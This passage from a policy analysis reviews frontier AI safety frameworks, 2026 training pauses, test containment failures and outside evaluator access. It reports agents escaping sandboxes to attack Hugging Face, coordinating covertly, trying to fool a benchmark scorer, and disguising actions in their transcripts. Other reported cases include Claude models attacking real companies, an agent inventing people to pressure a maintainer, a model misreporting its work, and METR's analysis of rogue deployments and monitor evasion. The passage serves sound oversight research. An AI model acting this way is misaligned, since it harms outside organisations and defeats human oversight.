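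Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The developer should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as producing training data or grading another model, so that it can undo the effects.

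A veto is stronger than the advisory role in the 2025 framework, because a head of safety who can block a run doesn't have to persuade the chief executive first. It is still a check by one employee on others. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi proposes extending the veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold it alone. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This is sensible, because a company that investigates only successful breaches could see dozens of failed escapes and learn nothing from them until one worked.

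OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" would make it difficult to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft manufacturer can use records of how often a part has failed, but no such records exist for an ability that first appears during a training run. Zvi calls the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

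Control Room requires an approved safety case for each research job, but given this admission, approval means that senior managers have accepted the argument without an established engineering standard to judge it by. The rule is still better than requiring no written argument, because managers who sign one have to state their assumptions and can be held to them later.

### How the published frameworks compare

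Most frontier developers publish less about their procedures than OpenAI does. The best overview of their commitments is METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, last updated in December 2025. It records which frameworks contain rules on when to test and when to stop. The table shows the results for five of the companies and what each uses as a trigger.

| Company | Rule on when to test | What triggers stronger measures | Condition for halting development | Condition for halting release |
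|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | A capability threshold | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | High or Critical capability | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | A "Critical Capability Level" | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | How far the model uniquely enables a catastrophe | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Numerical thresholds | No | Yes |

Six of the twelve companies had conditions for halting both development and release: the first four in the table, plus Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting release, and Magic and Nvidia only for halting development. Cohere had no conditions for halting either. A promise only to hold back a release doesn't cover risks that arise before release, such as theft, misuse by staff or a model escaping during training.

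A "yes" in the table can also stand for a weak promise. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated", which leaves Meta to judge what can be mitigated. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the same twelve companies' commitments in more detail, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

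METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for some internal or external oversight, which can range from a report to the board to review by an outside assessor. Such provisions may require little. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company's own leaders decide whether to proceed and can reject their advisers' recommendation.

Anthropic's entry is out of date. In February 2026 the company replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3, which dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. The new version relies on roadmaps of planned safety work and on published Risk Reports, such as the August report with its eight numbered claims about misalignment. This gives critics more to examine than a statement that a model is below a threshold. But publishing an argument doesn't commit the company to stop if critics find a serious fault in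 it.

The triggers have a gap as well. None of the three areas tracked by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, even though this kind of fault led OpenAI to withhold a model in September. Google DeepMind's framework comes closer, with a separate set of capability levels for misalignment. The size of a model can also serve as a trigger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly for models covered by the EU's AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't.

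### What stopped work in 2026

The companies' behaviour in 2026 is better evidence of whether tests can stop work than their frameworks are. A company may stop because a planned test produced a bad result or because something went wrong that its tests had failed to predict, and only the first case shows the tests working as intended.

| Decision | Part played by planned tests | Part played by an incident |
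|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses staff access to a long-running model (July) | They had missed the failures | Failures during staff use |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks (August) | Early evidence that Astra might be Critical | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI halts training of its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | None in the decision to stop | A model in training reached the internet |
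| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Poor results on alignment | None reported |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments (August) | None reported | Followed break-ins by Claude during tests |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (announced in November) | None reported | None, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI based its decisions in August on both a security incident and test results. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then assessed jobs one by one before letting them resume. It applied the strictest controls to Astra and other cybersecurity work because evaluations suggested that Astra might be Critical, so test results helped determine which work faced the longest delay. A significant number of Astra's jobs were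 still waiting for secure environments on 18 August.

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, the company strengthened and attacked its research environments and extended its monitoring. When OpenAI announced the pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and tests to gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI gives both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for acting, and outsiders cannot tell whether either alone would have been enough. The hold on the largest run is still a good example of tests as a condition for continuing, because OpenAI wanted results from smaller runs before it went ahead.

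About a month later, those precautions proved incomplete. On 20 September, a research model in training used a misconfiguration to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Singh dates the breach to 2 September, but other reports give 20 September, which also fits an 11-day halt because training resumed on 1 October.

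Tests affected how work resumed after this halt, though no planned test had caused it. OpenAI had left its research systems a few outside connections for functions such as logging and checking passwords. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI sent AI agents to attack these services, they found weaknesses in "almost every one". The Greek technology site InfoCom adds that these exercises contributed to the decision to train without live internet access. OpenAI says it will restore broader access when its safeguards justify it, but Engadget notes that the company didn't say what improvements this would take. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI has waited long enough.

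GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi, that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved in the September breach.

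Jain also described a trade-off between staying within the permitted scope and "avoiding laziness", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models when a task became difficult. The separate alignment tests mattered because a company that tested only whether its agent finished the job might have seen the new version as an improvement.

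This case shows only that OpenAI will act on a test when safety and customers' interests coincide, which is easier than acting when they conflict. A dishonest agent that ignores limits is also a bad product, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The decision also came eight days after the September breach, when OpenAI's training was halted and it was under heavy public attention. The company might have decided differently in a quieter month.

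Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, so incidents probably prompted these decisions. The company also delayed its next pretraining run, by six weeks according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic says no incident prompted this delay, though outsiders have only its word for that. If this is true, the company delayed the run because its preparations weren't ready, which is how conditions for starting should work.

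Incidents therefore played a part in most of the year's known stops, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in which a test alone was clearly enough. The public record probably understates what tests achieve, because a developer that finds a fault in a checkpoint and retrains it has little reason to announce this, and a test that prevents an incident leaves nothing to report. Even so, OpenAI's experience gives little reason to think its tests were catching the most serious problems in advance. In July the tests missed failures that staff then encountered, and in August the company attacked and strengthened its research environments, but a model got out a month later.

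The frameworks were also not very good predictors of when companies would stop. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for faults that its framework doesn't track as a category, and Anthropic delayed a training run after dropping its pledge to pause. Both companies were more cautious than their published thresholds required. That is welcome, but the extra caution is voluntary, so either company could abandon it.

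### The cost of testing and stopping

The most precise published figure for the extra computing these measures require is OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds 20%. Help Net Security specifies that this is 20% of the inference computing being monitored. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce output, not the computing used to train it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) similarly describes the overhead as "relative to the monitored workloads", but then overstates it by comparing it to dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing models.

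Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing, 40 of them for inference that it monitors. Monitoring adds 20% of 40, or 8 units, so the company needs 8% more computing overall. If it monitored everything, the monitors would use 20 units out of 120, or about a sixth of the total. In reinforcement learning, the 20% applies only to the computing used for the model's attempts at its tasks. The 20% is also an average, and the actual overhead varies.

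For comparison, a two-week pause is about 4% of a year, though a company can use its computers for other work in the meantime. eWeek expects the extra computing to reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the monitoring costs directly to customers.

The 20% doesn't include the engineers' time and the delays to research, which OpenAI calls substantial. Moving work into secure environments was slow, so the company had to prioritize, and it put safety and alignment research first. This was sensible, because a safety measure that delayed safety research would partly defeat its own purpose.

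Training without the internet creates its own practical difficulties. OpenAI had to build a large, searchable collection of stored web pages so that its agents could practise browsing without visiting live sites. One of its security engineers, writing anonymously, explained that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. According to InfoCom, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler had warned that separating data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, "in Iowa" or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

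By using stored web pages, OpenAI avoids part of the problem Adler described, because it can cut its models off from the internet without giving up its agents' training tasks. But a stored copy can't fully reproduce the live web, which changes constantly and responds to what an agent does. A model might also learn to recognise the copy as artificial, which would make its good behaviour there less informative.

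Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than cancelling a whole generation of models would have. OpenAI hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model, which would avoid repeating pretraining. Correcting a fault from pretraining would have been much more expensive.

The biggest drawback of a pause may be the advantage it gives competitors. OpenAI says it accepted this disadvantage when it stopped training, without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. Zvi suggested that Anthropic should respond by holding back its own next top models for a while, since it was ahead at the time. He acknowledged that competition law would make an official agreement risky. If every company paused for the same reasons, none would fall behind, but each has an incentive to continue while the others wait.

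OpenAI's answer is a common set of limits. At the start of December, it proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a defined level of capability. For the first such level, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the models. The company wants to base the levels on perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of *N* tokens:

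perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>,

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one.

A developer can measure perplexity at every checkpoint with little computation, and the trend is smooth enough to help it plan. But the result depends on the text used and on how the model divides it into tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare, according to InfoCom. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A more serious problem, which Pachocki also acknowledges, is that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers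 produce many of those improvements through reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more dangerous during that stage of training without its perplexity triggering a review.

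## When the tests themselves cause harm

Several of the incidents that stopped work in 2026 happened during safety tests. Testers give a model tools and weaken its safeguards to bring out its full ability, which also makes the test dangerous. If the test environment fails to contain the model, little else will stop it from attacking real computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company tests hacking ability without the safeguards it applies to models for customers, which is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

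Cybersecurity tests are especially risky because, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, they reward a model for persisting and working around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. Larger samples provide better evidence but also more chances for harm. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that a model attacks outsiders in fewer than one run in 10,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and nothing contains the model, 30,000 runs will produce about three real attacks.

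### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began a large round of tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, give these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.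 About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They did little damage to customers. Schneier (2026) notes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm, another "experiment that escaped the lab", a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

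### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI models that sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. Its staff had recorded more than 17,000 events and tried to analyse them with commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, which they ran on their own computers. The blocked requests delayed the investigation of an attack by agents from which OpenAI had removed safeguards.

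OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the ExploitGym agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

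OpenAI could have found out sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed other cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an earlier ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, after repairing internal software the agents had overloaded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

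OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so they may do less well against an attack that looks different.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they had already found the flags by other means. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported a month earlier in late July, was that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them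 pass the test.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have got full marks by submitting what they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, although it also reports that agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. Both motives probably played a part, but the second, which Wijk and colleagues emphasise, fits the attack better, because an agent that already has the flag and thinks its task is impossible has little use for a solution. Keeping answers off the internet could prevent such attacks if agents were only looking for answers, but if impossible tasks drove them to cheat, testers also need to check that each task has a solution and give agents an acceptable way to report that one doesn't.

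Nobody has found evidence that the agents had a goal beyond the test, but they often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained actions the agent had disguised. All the cases they found were small trials, but they couldn't rule out better disguised ones. When containment fails, testers may therefore lose some of the evidence they need to work out what happened.

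### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

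Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, such as reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

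These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of agents involved is fairly reliable, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that the investigators had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The conclusion about motive is less certain, because it depends on interpreting the agents' written reasoning, and Sol selected many of the passages the investigators read. It is still better supported than the early accounts, which came out before anyone outside OpenAI had seen the transcripts.

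OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered events up to 13 July and so left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate.

### Anthropic's three break-ins and the Institute's 122 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that in six of them, the earliest in April, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The runs used test environments from Irregular, the company that later tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environments had internet access, although Claude was told they didn't.

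The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but continued its attack and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish one.

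In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By the end of August, it also blamed the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It later admitted that it had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. The August explanation is more convincing, because the open connection explains how Claude reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that one was real.

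The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The Institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

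| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access during the test | Blocked, but agents got around the restrictions | Left open by mistake | Deliberately open |
| Scale | About 700 agents in the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, months after the earliest case | The Institute's security team |

The Institute's rate of 8% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's rate of about one run in 23,500, because the Institute counted every unsanctioned action in a single hard test with open internet access, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a much larger collection of tests. The figures aren't evidence that the Institute was more careless, or that Claude is usually safe when a test goes wrong.

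### Whether to wait for proof of containment

All three organisations responded by containing their tests better and monitoring them more closely. A stricter policy would be to hold back the most dangerous tests until the tester has proved that the containment works. There is a good moral argument for this, because Hugging Face and the organisations that Claude attacked never agreed to take part in an experiment. It would also have ruled out the Institute's test, and would probably have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, since a careful check of the connections should have shown that internet access was open.

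It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox beforehand, but the sandbox failed. Testers can't be certain what a new model can break out of until they have measured its abilities. If a model tries to escape and fails, that is another null result, with the usual weaknesses.

Postponing a test doesn't make a model safe if the company continues to train and use it. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission during training in May, before the July tests. A rule that applied only to safety tests would not have prevented this. A consistent rule would restrict any work, including training, in which an insufficiently contained model can use tools.

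Requiring proof is therefore too strict, but testers can reasonably be required to meet demanding conditions and show that the result is worth the risk. The July tests look hard to justify by that standard. OpenAI never intended to release the main model, so no release depended on its score, although the result might have helped the company prepare for later models.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had resumed both internal and external ones by 31 August. It now sets conditions of this kind for outside testers, who must agree to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds. Because of the halt, outside testers could not measure the hacking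 skills of Anthropic's unreleased models for several weeks.

### What containment costs in realism

Some of these precautions barely reduce what testers can learn. A monitor that only watches for attacks on outsiders doesn't change what a model can do, provided it doesn't mistake legitimate hacking for an escape and end the run early. Removing impossible tasks also loses almost no information, since every model fails them regardless of skill. Before July, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. But testers can't delete every unsolved task, because the first model to solve one may be showing a dangerous new ability. They have to find out which tasks are solvable, which can be difficult.

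Cutting off the internet has a bigger drawback, because a model tested offline may score lower than the same model in a criminal's hands. AISI had left access open because a capable human attacker would have it and because agents needed to download tools. It is now building finer controls that let through only the connections a test needs, and it requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic runs tests offline by default but allows exceptions if the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope. OpenAI faces a similar problem in training, where it has replaced the live internet with stored web pages.

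Clear instructions do little harm to a capability evaluation but can undermine an alignment evaluation. Anthropic recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no connection. This doesn't make the model worse at hacking, and it avoids the false belief that misled Claude. But an alignment evaluation may be meant to test whether a model respects unstated limits. GPT-6 Astra rarely went out of scope when its instructions clearly ruled out the internet, so testers who always gave such instructions would have missed most of its misbehaviour.

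Keeping the ordinary safeguards on would prevent many attacks, but it would also change what the test measures. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That result is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but it doesn't show what a thief could do with stolen weights.

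Researchers can study some dangerous behaviour without any outside connection. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat, then tested it in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. Another AI model simulated the response to every action. The model being tested broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree, which supports the company's view that cheating during training contributes to such attacks. This method suits alignment evaluations, as long as the model doesn't recognise the simulation. It is much less useful for measuring hacking skill, because the simulating model determines whether each attack works. Capability evaluations therefore still need real software to attack.

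## Outside evaluators and what they are allowed to see

The accepted explanation of the attack on Hugging Face changed after three outsiders read the agents' transcripts, which they could do only because OpenAI gave them access. Outsiders never check most of the results in a system card this way. The developer chooses the tests, runs them, keeps the data and makes money when it releases the model. Its results may be accurate, but readers can't tell whether the tests were thorough or careless.

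A developer can also mislead without saying anything untrue. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

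METR also interpreted the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Three levels of access

The conclusions an outside evaluator can draw depend on what the developer shows them and how long they have to look. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They combine the three into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3.

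At AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access: they can send the model requests and read its answers and chain of thought, but can't look inside it. They can also test earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version, and switch off the safety classifiers. The developer tells them the model's standing instructions, tools and safeguards. Evaluators can show that a danger exists by finding it, but if they find nothing, they can offer only basic assurance, because they have sampled a tiny share of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

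AL2 adds "grey-box" access. Evaluators can train the model further on their own data, which may bring out an ability that ordinary prompting misses. They can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure". A black-box tester would need to send the request about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, whereas a grey-box tester can read the probability after sending it once. The developer also explains how it ran its own evaluations, so outsiders can judge whether it tried hard enough. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.

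At AL3, evaluators have "white-box" access to the model's activations and can use the probes for evaluation awareness that Apollo wants outsiders to have. They also receive full transcripts of the developer's own tests, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the rules on which employees can use the model. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results, and suggest it when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. But they wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on any model with private weights.

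All three levels require at least 20 working days, and AL3 requires more, but UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model and release a version different from the one the evaluators tested.

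Deeper access also creates security risks. An evaluator could use the word probabilities to work out a model's undisclosed size, or misuse a version that never refuses. Evaluators who work with several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts and having people read sensitive documents on site, as companies in other industries do. They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

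The three levels were designed for testing a model's dangerous capabilities. Even at AL3, an evaluator would learn little about whether staff respond to alarms or what the company's agents have done recently, so evaluators have to study the company itself to find out.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought. The companies also shared confidential information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts to make public, and then published a combined report. Because the assessment covered a period of internal use,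 METR can repeat it without waiting for a model release.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission, and how hard one would be to shut down. It organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents' weaknesses included stealth and anticipating an opponent, and a rogue deployment would need both skills to survive for long.

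To assess motive, METR gave little weight to staged tests of misbehaviour and relied more on real incidents, drawn from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own experience of models that cheated. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. It knew of no case outside an artificial scenario in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Relying on real incidents avoids much of the problem of evaluation awareness, but it misses any incidents that nobody noticed.

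An agent's opportunity to do harm depended on the companies' monitoring. Their monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and an agent might be able to disable or fool them. David Rein managed this with modest effort when he played a hostile Claude at Anthropic, but the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. A real model would have had to write notes like these, because the models of the time depended on written reasoning for hard tasks. METR was confident of this partly because it had information about the models' architecture that ruled out long chains of unwritten reasoning, which nobody could have ruled out by reading the models' answers.

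METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept it running once the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days without the company noticing. This resembles a small rogue deployment, although investigators found no sign that those agents were pursuing any goal beyond succeeding in their test.

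METR's conclusion covers only direct attempts to take control. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) quotes the report as excluding "all forms of indirect undermining of human control". The conclusion would not cover, for example, an agent that secretly altered the next model's training data.

The terms of the pilot also limit what readers can infer. Any company could withdraw without explanation until it had approved its confidential information for publication, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant. It also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and mattered little to its conclusions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. A reader commented below the online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more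 than the company needs the evaluation". This fairly describes voluntary evaluation, but the companies did give up some control, because METR could publish its report without the company approval that earlier agreements had required for certain reports.

### What METR proposed in October

On 14 October 2026, METR published a proposal for later assessments. Evaluators would first broadly survey the misbehaviour a developer has already recorded, then run their own searches and experiments to find out whether the record understates the risk.

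The second step matters because a clean record may only mean that the monitors are poor. Suppose a company's monitors have flagged 40 serious cases. Evaluators closely read a random sample of transcripts and find ten serious cases, of which the monitors had flagged four. The monitors therefore seem to catch about 40% of cases, and the true total is probably nearer 100, though with a sample this small the total could be anywhere from about 54 to 330. The estimate would still be too low if the evaluators also missed some well-hidden misbehaviour, which is a good reason to also run experiments that try to provoke it.

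METR says evaluators running such experiments should ideally have access to the company's code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that this would include training code and the tools the company uses to simulate its systems. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

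Six days later, METR published a review done under older terms, without this access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during its check. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence in the report, but they couldn't search the company's records for evidence it had left out.

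### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

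Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access similar to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in that tier, and six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

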